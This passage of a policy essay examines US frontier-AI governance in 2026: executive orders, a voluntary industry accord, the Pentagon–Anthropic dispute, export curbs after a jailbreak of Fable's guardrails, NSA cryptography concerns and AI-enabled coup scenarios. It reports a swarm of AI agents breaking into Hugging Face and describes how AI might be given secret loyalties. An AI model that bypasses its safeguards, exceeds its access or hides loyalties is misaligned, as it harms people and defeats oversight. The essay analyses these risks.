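Trump's executive order on frontier AI models was weakened before he signed it. An early unsigned version would have made government review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later version made the review voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with each model. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the signing because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing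 AI Cyber Threats* (2026). Trump said he worried that the order would make American companies lose their lead while China was competing hard, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Twelve days later he signed a version that limited the government's access to 30 days.

Almost every duty in the text the White House published falls on the government. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies could share and fix software flaws. The Department of Homeland Security had 30 days to issue instructions for defending federal computers. The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who hack with AI. Within 60 days, several agencies had to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at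 hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the companies. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model counts as covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the partners who get it next. The order does not require participating companies to fix what the government finds or to hold a model back if officials object. Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authority for compulsory licensing or approval of new models, and another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court.

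In the text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which for a model like Mythos happens well before the public gets it. Some news reports instead described the 30 days as a review before public release. Under the text, the government gets the model before the banks and software firms that need to patch their systems. That is useful against hackers, but the threshold depends only on hacking ability. A model that hid its aims from its testers, or one that could help a novice make a biological weapon, would be reviewed only if it was also good at hacking.

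The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to let a testing centre in the Commerce Department examine new models, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since followed. The order mostly put the NSA in charge of an existing practice and added a classified threshold.

Outsiders have since had little chance to judge how well the framework works, because the administration has kept it private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Beatrice Nolan, Fortune, 2026) describes an August meeting at the White House where officials tried to clear up confusion with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, while smaller labs complained. On 9 September the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a coalition letter asking Trump to release the framework. Secrecy may be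 reasonable for the hacking test, since publishing it would help attackers, but it is hard to see why the rules for taking part need to be secret.

People who usually disagree about regulation disliked different parts of the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that officials could use their say over trusted partners to punish companies that had quarrelled with the administration. The Pentagon was already in court with Anthropic for labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Sean Cooksey (2026), a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a minor win for the tech industry" and thought the order otherwise much the same as earlier drafts. Anthropic praised the order, while OpenAI asked, on paper, for stricter rules than the government would impose. OpenAI's blueprint would make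 testing by the Commerce centre compulsory for the most powerful models and add independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. It would do so by writing state laws into federal law, which Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes as "reverse federalism".

Safety advocates can fairly count the order as a gain, because an administration that was hostile to AI rules now has a process for looking at dangerous models before they spread. But officials acted because an American model could break into American computers, which would have worried them even if China had no AI industry. China came up as a reason to postpone the order.

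### The race as a reason to have fewer rules

The campaign against California's SB 1047 was an early test of the argument. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have been the first American law to make companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to tell their representatives that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were, so the veto doesn't show that the China argument worked. California and New York have since passed narrower laws on frontier models.

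The argument was also common in the Senate. Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) covers all six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She found that the witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and that speakers presented stricter approaches as anything from unworkable to anti-American. Leach used thematic analysis, which means reading the testimony closely and sorting it by recurring ideas. This method can show which arguments were respectable at the hearings, but not which senators they persuaded.

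The China argument has not always persuaded Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said America would lose the arms race to China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In September, Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, still said that beating China should come before regulation.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, brought the argument into the executive branch. Its opening line says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan aimed to remove regulatory barriers, speed up data centre construction, discourage states from regulating AI and increase government purchases of AI, above all by the military. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the plan as applying mainly to the government rather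 than to companies.

Parts of the plan were good for safety. It recommended federal research on how AI systems work inside and how to control them, government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could help someone make a pathogen. An adviser who worked on those passages could reasonably think the effort was worthwhile. But those passages dealt with what agencies fund and test, not with what anyone could require of the labs, which the passages on regulation covered.

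The administration kept this division. In March 2026 the White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to give national security agencies enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for their dangers. It also urged Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI, according to ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026). The Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), and a bipartisan draft bill would suspend certain state AI laws.

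### "Whoever wins AI wins"

When Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, Trump had the chance to treat safety as a national security issue at the request of industry leaders. The next day, he accepted that there could be guardrails but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also thought that winning would itself help with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

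The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* recounts that over the next few days Trump called the danger "a hoax" in a live phone call with Jensen Huang and wrote that the only safeguard the nation needs is a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. Sacks instead suspected "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies, Anthropic among them, wanted rules that would protect them from newer rivals.

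Sacks also made a better argument. He wrote that if a company's unreleased models are frightening enough to justify slowing down, it can do so without anyone's permission, and that it has a selfish reason to, because it could face enormous damages if its product enabled a serious cyberattack. Both points are true, and Anthropic has since delayed a training run on its own. But a lab that slows alone falls behind the other American labs, which was why Amodei had asked for common limits. Fear of lawsuits is also a poor safeguard against losing control of an AI, since a company can't pay for a disaster that ruins everyone.

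Two weeks later the White House offered the labs its own agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to ensure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team is to check that these controls work, an outside auditor is to assess them, and an independent board committee is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length.

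This covers more than the June order did, because it deals with alignment as well as hacking and applies while a model is still in training. It is a decent description of what a careful lab should do. Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties or means of enforcement, and it leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It also includes no promise to give auditors the same access as employees, which Amodei had offered for Anthropic. If a company chooses its own auditor and decides what the auditor sees, the auditor could easily miss important problems.

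Vance presented the accord as the administration's preferred alternative to regulation, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Zachary Basu of Axios summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump again cited China that day as the reason America could not slow down, according to CNN reporting relayed in Romanian by Calea Europeană's *Marile companii americane din domeniul AI au semnat la Casa Albă* (2026).

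The accord could still matter because its signatories agree that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Six companies and a president have signed a list of steps that a member of Congress could turn into a bill, and any of them would find it awkward to call those steps unworkable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against companies that deceive the public about their practices, so a lab that publicly promised audits and then skipped them would take some legal risk.

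On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor, who report to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump said its job is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to the Tribune's *Trump forms Super Intelligence Force to cement US dominance in next-gen AI*.

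The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to study the risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also examine how companies report AI hacks and other incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better. This work is sensible, since proper incident reports would give officials better evidence than company assurances. Clayton has already indicated how he weighs risk against opportunity, telling The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, whose testing centre has the most experience of examining the labs' models.

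### Would safety rules lose the race?

Trump, Cruz and Andreessen Horowitz all assume that safety rules would take away a meaningful part of America's lead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". It rests on the view that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight could. Abiri sets aside whether there really is a race and asks whether the sacrifice would be worth making if there were.

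The argument for dropping safety rules to stay ahead of China has to meet three conditions, and Abiri thinks it fails all of them. First, the lead a country gains by dropping rules has to last, but the gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Second, the rules have to seriously slow innovation, but well-designed ones often help it by reducing uncertainty for companies and investors. Third, the extra speed has to make the country safer overall. Abiri argues that deregulation would instead leave Americans more exposed to AI-generated propaganda in the short run, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

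The argument about lasting leads is strong, though overall test scores like these probably understate the gap. The argument about innovation rests largely on research into environmental rules, which reviews find generally have small effects on competitiveness. But a lab with a seven-month lead might not have the decades that a car industry has to recover the cost of a new standard. The security argument is also incomplete, since American rules do nothing about a dangerous open-weight model from a Chinese lab. They would still reduce the danger from American models, which are more capable and so, for now, more likely to cause the worst accidents.

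Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated that the main safety proposals of the time would add roughly 1% to the cost of training a frontier model. These proposals asked labs to take steps such as publishing their safety policies and testing for dangerous abilities. A loss of that size would be barely noticeable next to America's advantage in compute.

If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the rate Aschenbrenner uses, a lab that gives up a share *s* of its compute falls behind by log(1/(1 − *s*))/log 9 years. Giving up 1% puts it less than two days behind.

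| Change | Rough effect on a seven-month American lead |
|---|---|
| Safety rules take 1% of American labs' compute | 2 days shorter |
| Safety rules take 10% | 2.5 weeks shorter |
| Safety rules take 25% | 7 weeks shorter |
| China admits the 600,000 H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong | 7 weeks shorter |

The last row uses the Institute for Progress estimate of China's compute and counts an H200 as one H100. If effective compute grew only threefold a year, every figure would double. Either way, Washington has licensed chip sales that could shrink the lead as much as a rule that took away a quarter of the labs' compute. Such a rule would be a far heavier burden than anything in SB 1047 or the June order. An official who approves those sales and then opposes a testing rule because of China is not really trying to protect the lead.

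Alexander's estimate counts money and compute, but the scarce resources at a lab may be calendar time and a few dozen senior researchers. A compulsory 30-day review that could not overlap with the lab's own testing would delay a release by a month, which is much more than two days. It is less clear whether this would shorten the lead, since Chinese labs that copy American releases would have to wait too. A rule that delayed the lab's own use of a model would shorten the lead more, because the model might be helping to build its successor.

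Rules also tend to expand, and opponents of SB 1047 worried less about its text than about how regulators and courts might later interpret it. The head of the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and let China surge ahead. A single federal rule would address the complaint about a patchwork, and OpenAI has proposed one. The administration has so far put more effort into blocking state laws than into replacing them.

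Another concern, which Sacks emphasises, is the cost to smaller companies. A fixed cost that is trivial for OpenAI could cripple a firm of twenty people, and The Decoder suggests that compulsory review would favour rich labs and might shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Lawmakers can deal with most of this by applying the rules only to models above a high threshold, as the June order does. The remaining problem is fairness between American companies, which has little to do with China because small firms are not what keeps America ahead.

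The estimate also covers only light rules, not a long pause. Politicians who say that safety rules would let China win the AI race are roughly right about a long unilateral halt, but badly wrong about testing, audits and incident reports, which are most of the measures proposed in Congress and state legislatures.

### Gains and losses

The leverage claim holds only if officials do more than listen. The strategy has won access. People with safety backgrounds helped to write the chip controls, and the labs' leaders can have lunch with the president. The survival of the Commerce Department's testing centre also counts in the strategy's favour. Biden's officials founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the Trump administration took "safety" out of its name and told it to concentrate on national security. Much else from the Biden years did not survive, but the centre's staff are still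 testing models.

Officials have been much less willing to impose binding rules on American labs. The federal government has used compulsion against Chinese chip buyers and once against an American model, when it used export powers to shut down Fable 5 in an emergency. Everything else it currently asks of the labs is voluntary. Biden's mandatory reporting rule lasted about fifteen months.

It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the advocates. They probably deserve only part of the credit for the June order, because the NSA would have wanted to see Mythos even if nobody from Open Philanthropy's network had worked in the White House. They probably also deserve only part of the blame for the losses, because companies would have used China to argue against regulation without their help. Zuckerberg was already doing so in 2018, and Rendall and colleagues quote him calling,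 in August 2026, for action to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Support from safety advocates still strengthened the China argument. Listeners may suspect a commercial motive when Sacks or Cruz says that China must not win, but Anthropic, RAND and former safety researchers sound disinterested when they say that the first country to build powerful AI could dominate the rest. That premise makes every delay look reckless. They usually add that the leader should use its lead carefully, but officials have adopted the premise and mostly ignored the advice. An adviser could try to avoid this by arguing for safety rules on grounds that don't depend on a race, as the Mythos case did. Officials acted on that case within two months, though they watered down the result.

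The main rules that now bind frontier labs came from California and New York, where legislators wrote them mostly as ordinary public safety law. The rules are modest, and Congress could override them. But so far, advocates who wanted to put American labs under a legal duty would have done better in Sacramento than in Washington.

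## What the state does with the support it gets

People who help a government hope to influence it, but the government usually gains more influence over them. A lab that sells to the Pentagon hires staff with security clearances, adapts its models to classified networks and comes to rely on the income. It also needs export licences, electricity for its data centres and access to officials. Think tanks and advisers rely on access too, and officials can withdraw it simply by not replying to them. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Once one side has invested heavily in a relationship, the other can demand new terms, because leaving would mean losing much of that investment.

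A government can also change its aims or leaders, and its supporters can't take back the help they gave. Tarun Chhabra worked on the 2022 chip controls in Biden's White House and then joined Anthropic. In June 2026, Trump's Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic.

When a government and a supplier are in a dispute, the supplier can only stop selling, but the government can use powers meant for foreign adversaries, as American officials did in 2026.

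### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and for a while it seemed likely to get a larger role in military AI, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. By early 2026 the two sides were arguing about terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026).

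An "any lawful purpose" standard would allow more than Anthropic's limits do, because American law is looser. The government can legally buy Americans' private data in bulk, as Amodei has complained, and a model could search it on a scale human analysts never could. No US law bans fully autonomous weapons either.

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for firms from hostile countries. He ordered the Pentagon's contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic and gave the company six months to hand its work to another provider (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026).

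Officials had used two legal powers, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The courts disagreed. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reports that in March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the broader ban and rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the law lets officials brand an American company a potential adversary. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in the same dispute. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them, and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model.

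The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the legal test depends on what a company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

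The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems, and its contractors must certify that they don't use Claude in military work. Other agencies can still use it. Anthropic has said it is considering further review. Four days after the ruling, Anthropic's leader signed the White House accord on AI safety alongside Trump.

The Pentagon has a serious argument that an elected government, not a company, should decide how its armed forces fight, and that a commander can't rely on software whose maker might change it in the middle of a war. Pentagon lawyers said that Anthropic could cut off its software at any time because of its "ideological" views, so they too feared a hold-up. These concerns were a reason to buy from another company, but they didn't justify Hegseth's original order, which would have stopped a company that makes aircraft parts from using Claude in its accounts department.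 The government also weakened its own case. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that while government lawyers were defending the label in May, officials were working out how to adopt Anthropic's Mythos model against cyberattacks.

In this case state power made AI less safe by weakening one of the few outside checks on a government's use of AI against its own citizens. It had little effect on the risk of losing control of AI. Every other lab now knows that if it puts limits like Anthropic's in a contract, it may lose the contract and military contractors may become wary of its products. Anthropic kept its limits and could evidently afford to, since it went public in November. A start-up that makes most of its money from the Pentagon, or a think tank with one government funder, probably couldn't.

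### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off every foreign national from both models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The company had a few hours to comply. It couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*.

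The government acted because Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, had found a jailbreak that got round Fable's guardrails and gave access to the hacking ability of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*). Anthropic also called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

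On 26 June officials let about 100 American organisations use Mythos again, most of them companies that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June they lifted all the controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to find and fix security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes his letter.

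The promise about future models matters most. Ten days before the suspension, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which denies officials any authority to require licenses for new models. Commerce then used export law to impose almost the same requirement on one company. In the same weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default. Sam Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

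The suspension made AI slightly safer but much more national. Officials took a known weakness seriously and got promises that no law had ever secured from an American lab. But the promises came in a letter and bind only one company, and a later commerce secretary could disregard them.

The order also classified users by nationality, which has little to do with how dangerous they are. It would have allowed access to an American criminal but barred a Canadian safety researcher at Anthropic. For two weeks, the suspension cut off defenders who were using the model to find flaws. According to Financial Express, the NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos too.

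Anthropic had given Indian companies early access to Mythos only days before the cut-off. This is a problem for Amodei's entente strategy, which offers to share the benefits of AI, because Indian ministers now have good reason to doubt an offer that Washington can withdraw so quickly.

### The NSA and the codes

During 2026 at least three labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind cryptography, which keeps messages, bank payments and passwords private. The labs hadn't broken any important code, but they thought they plausibly could with enough compute, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

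The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The New York Times first reported the request, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results.

Accounts differ on whether the labs complied. Reuters' sources said Anthropic had held off since October and Google's work had stopped in November, according to Faisal's *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026). OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop giving the company's models cryptographic problems because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". But the company didn't stop all such work, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research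 Into Breaking Encryption*.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They announced no pause and defended testing models for the ability to find such weaknesses, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. AFP took this to mean that the tests were continuing (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026).

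Both accounts could be true. The labs may have stopped open-ended research into new attacks while a few people kept testing what unreleased models can do. Nobody outside the labs and the government can tell whether that is what happened.

In response, the NSA, the national cyber director and the government's cybersecurity agency also urged companies on 2 December to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses don't affect the official versions of those codes. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up the switch in their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

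This is the best evidence so far that working with the strongest state can make AI safer. Officials learned of a dangerous ability before anyone had used it, asked the most advanced labs to go slower, and warned everyone else. China was a reason for caution because it might steal the research if the labs did it. The labs made the usual argument for going ahead, that a rival would get there first, while the security agency asked them to wait.

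VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he likens to a "secret regulatory regime". If he is right, Washington controls American labs more closely than its public documents suggest, and the people who spent years explaining AI risks to security officials can claim some credit. But outsiders can't judge whether the NSA's standards are strict enough, and the next NSA director could drop them without the public noticing. The request also concerned only one narrow ability and did nothing to slow the development of AI that helps build its successors, which worries Amodei more.

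The NSA has conflicting interests, since it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting America's. In the 1970s it secretly strengthened the American standard cipher, DES, against a kind of attack not yet publicly known. It also pushed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break. It later kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so it could use it for spying. Someone stole the tool it had built to exploit the flaw, and hackers used it in the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

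The NSA is considering whether to ask for a first look at any important code-breaking result that AI produces, and to require security clearances for people who do this work. Clearances generally go only to American citizens. A first look could help the agency warn the public or keep the result for itself as a weapon, and the labs could not tell which it had done.

### A single national project

If working with the state gives safety advocates some influence, building AI inside the state might give them more. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project's orders the highest priority rating,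 so suppliers would have to fill them before almost any others.

The recommendation wouldn't necessarily have created a single lab, since the government would have been paying several companies. It aimed to get AGI first and contained no safety requirements.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted a more complete takeover, with the government running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and researchers from the top labs working together in a secure facility. He thought it absurd to leave superintelligence to start-ups, and compared it to letting Uber improvise the development of atomic bombs.

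Competition among American labs keeps any one of them from using the national lead for caution. A single project would have no domestic rivals, so it could use the whole lead for safety if it chose to. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams also generally meant a lower risk of disaster.

The lead might also grow. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest American lab has a quarter of the country's frontier compute and that a merger gives it the rest. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Aschenbrenner's figures, this fourfold increase equals about seven and a half months of growth, which would roughly double the present lead.

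Better security is another argument for moving the work to a single government site. Companies that are racing one another are reluctant to adopt measures strict enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service, and one site would be easier to guard than half a dozen company campuses.

Forethought, which studies how societies might handle very powerful AI, examined this case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and judged the effects on security and on the race with China unclear. A government project could be safer from theft, but it would be a more tempting target, and the government could also help separate labs protect themselves. Merging the labs would end the race among them, but it might convince Beijing that the United States was seeking dominance. Bureaucracy and the loss of competition might also slow the project down. Forethought leaned against centralising,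 mainly because it would put so much power in so few hands.

### How a few people could take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes three ways in which AI could free a would-be dictator from depending on people who might refuse orders.

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. A president could do this openly, one department at a time, and call it modernisation.
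- A developer could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that look neutral, so that they would turn on the government that had bought them. A spy with access to training might manage the same thing.
- A small group could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

One national project would make the last of these much easier, because nobody outside it would have comparable AI to resist with. Its effect on secret loyalties is harder to predict. Inspectors could examine one project more thoroughly than six companies, but the inspectors would all answer to the same government. A project that hid its work from China would also hide it from journalists and most of Congress.

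Secrecy also makes ordinary mistakes harder to catch. Amazon, not Anthropic, found the hole in Fable's guardrails. OpenAI and Anthropic found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, which gives officials more reason to believe both. If the head of a single project wrongly decided that a model was safe to run, no other lab could show otherwise.

However, more labs means more chances of a fatal mistake. If each of five labs had a 10% chance of making one, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that at least one did would be about 41%. Labs use similar methods, so their mistakes are probably related, which would put the true figure between 10% and 41%. A single project would be safer on this count if its own chance of a fatal mistake stayed near 10%, but that chance might be higher with nobody outside to catch errors.

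### Are companies any more accountable?

Supporters of a national project can fairly reply that voters can remove a president but not the head of OpenAI or xAI. The labs are private organisations that largely police themselves, and Davidson and his co-authors count company executives among the people who might use AI to seize power. Aschenbrenner argued that trusting a chief executive would be stranger than trusting the government, because American checks and balances have survived for more than two centuries and the government has controlled nuclear weapons for most of a century without using them to overthrow the constitution.

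The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks, because AI could help a president read everyone's messages, replace disloyal officials or arrest protesters, and a nuclear bomb can't. The checks that worked for the bomb also relied on people, including officers who could refuse an illegal order.

The reply does show that companies don't deserve more trust than governments. The better argument for keeping them separate is that each can obstruct the other. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and take the government to court, and two judges could publicly rule in opposite ways. Inside a national project, the same disagreement would have been between a few officials and an employee they could dismiss.

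Forethought's own proposals for preventing a coup depend on disagreements of this kind. Davidson and his co-authors want AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, and they want governments to accept such rules in their contracts. They also recommend that several independent bodies share access to the best AI. In September 2026 the appeals court let the Pentagon blacklist a supplier partly because the supplier had built restrictions into its model. A national project set up by this administration would probably start without the safeguard Forethought considers most important.

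Supporters could get most of what they want without merging the labs. Congress could put the same limits on every leading American lab, as the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests, and the NSA could help guard them against theft. The labs could then slow down together. The country would give up the gain from pooled compute, about seven and a half months on the rough figures above. That is a large loss for someone whose greatest fear is a Chinese victory, but it is probably worth accepting for someone equally afraid of what an unchecked American government might do with superintelligence.

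## How China reads and answers American racing

Nearly every argument for hurrying, whether by dropping safety rules or merging the labs, assumes that China is racing too. If it isn't, Washington is taking risks to beat a rival with other aims, and may persuade that rival to race.

### How two cautious governments can start a race

A security dilemma can arise even if neither side wants to attack the other. Suppose the United States builds data centres to serve banks and hospitals, and stops selling advanced chips to China because it worries about the Chinese army. Chinese officials can see the data centres in satellite images but not what runs inside them, and they know that the same chips can train a chatbot or a system for finding submarines. To be cautious, they assume the worst, subsidise Chinese chips and spend more on military AI. American officials know that their own motives were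 harmless, so they read the Chinese response as hostile and build more. Each round gives both governments stronger evidence that the other is racing.

This is harder to escape with AI than it was with missiles. In 1961, spy satellite photographs helped end the American fear of a missile gap, but no photograph could do the same for AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

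Intentions are hard to read too. Robert Jervis, the political scientist who wrote the classic account of the security dilemma in 1978, thought it was worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Whether AI favours attackers is still disputed, but AI clearly meets the second condition. The skill that let Claude Mythos Preview find flaws in Firefox for its makers to fix would also let a hacker find them first.

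*Beyond the AI Race*, by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that talk of a race encourages officials to read even precautions as hostile moves, and that they may mistake an AI failure for an attack. Hugging Face is an American-based company, so when a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into it in the summer of 2026, nobody suspected a foreign government of ordering an act of war. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing would have had only OpenAI's word that it was an accident.

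### What Beijing wants from AI

The Chinese government's main AI policy is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, which aims to put AI into factories, laboratories, schools and public services. It targets 70% penetration of AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Rebecca Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats these targets as a way to show officials and companies where to put their effort. Transformer reports that the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population.

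The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, guides policy until 2030. AI appears in it 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists run from Stanford University. But AGI gets less than half a sentence, which *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on an online forum, translates as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" and doesn't suggest a machine that matches people. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that AGI was missing from the government's 2026 work report, and infers that officials see it as a longer-term goal. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the central government's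 tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the world's 28 smartest language models.

How China allocates its chips is better evidence of its intentions than the wording of its plans. A government rushing to build superintelligence would probably gather its best chips for one or two labs, because a frontier training run needs an enormous number in one place. Transformer found no concerted effort to do this. The Five-Year Plan does include a national computing network, with a platform for monitoring and scheduling computing power across the country. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that the aim is to send work to data centres with idle chips. Only about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing is in the cloud, by one state-backed estimate, compared with about 60% in the United States, so many chips sit in small,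 underused installations. The network is meant to reduce this waste, and it spreads computing power across the economy.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

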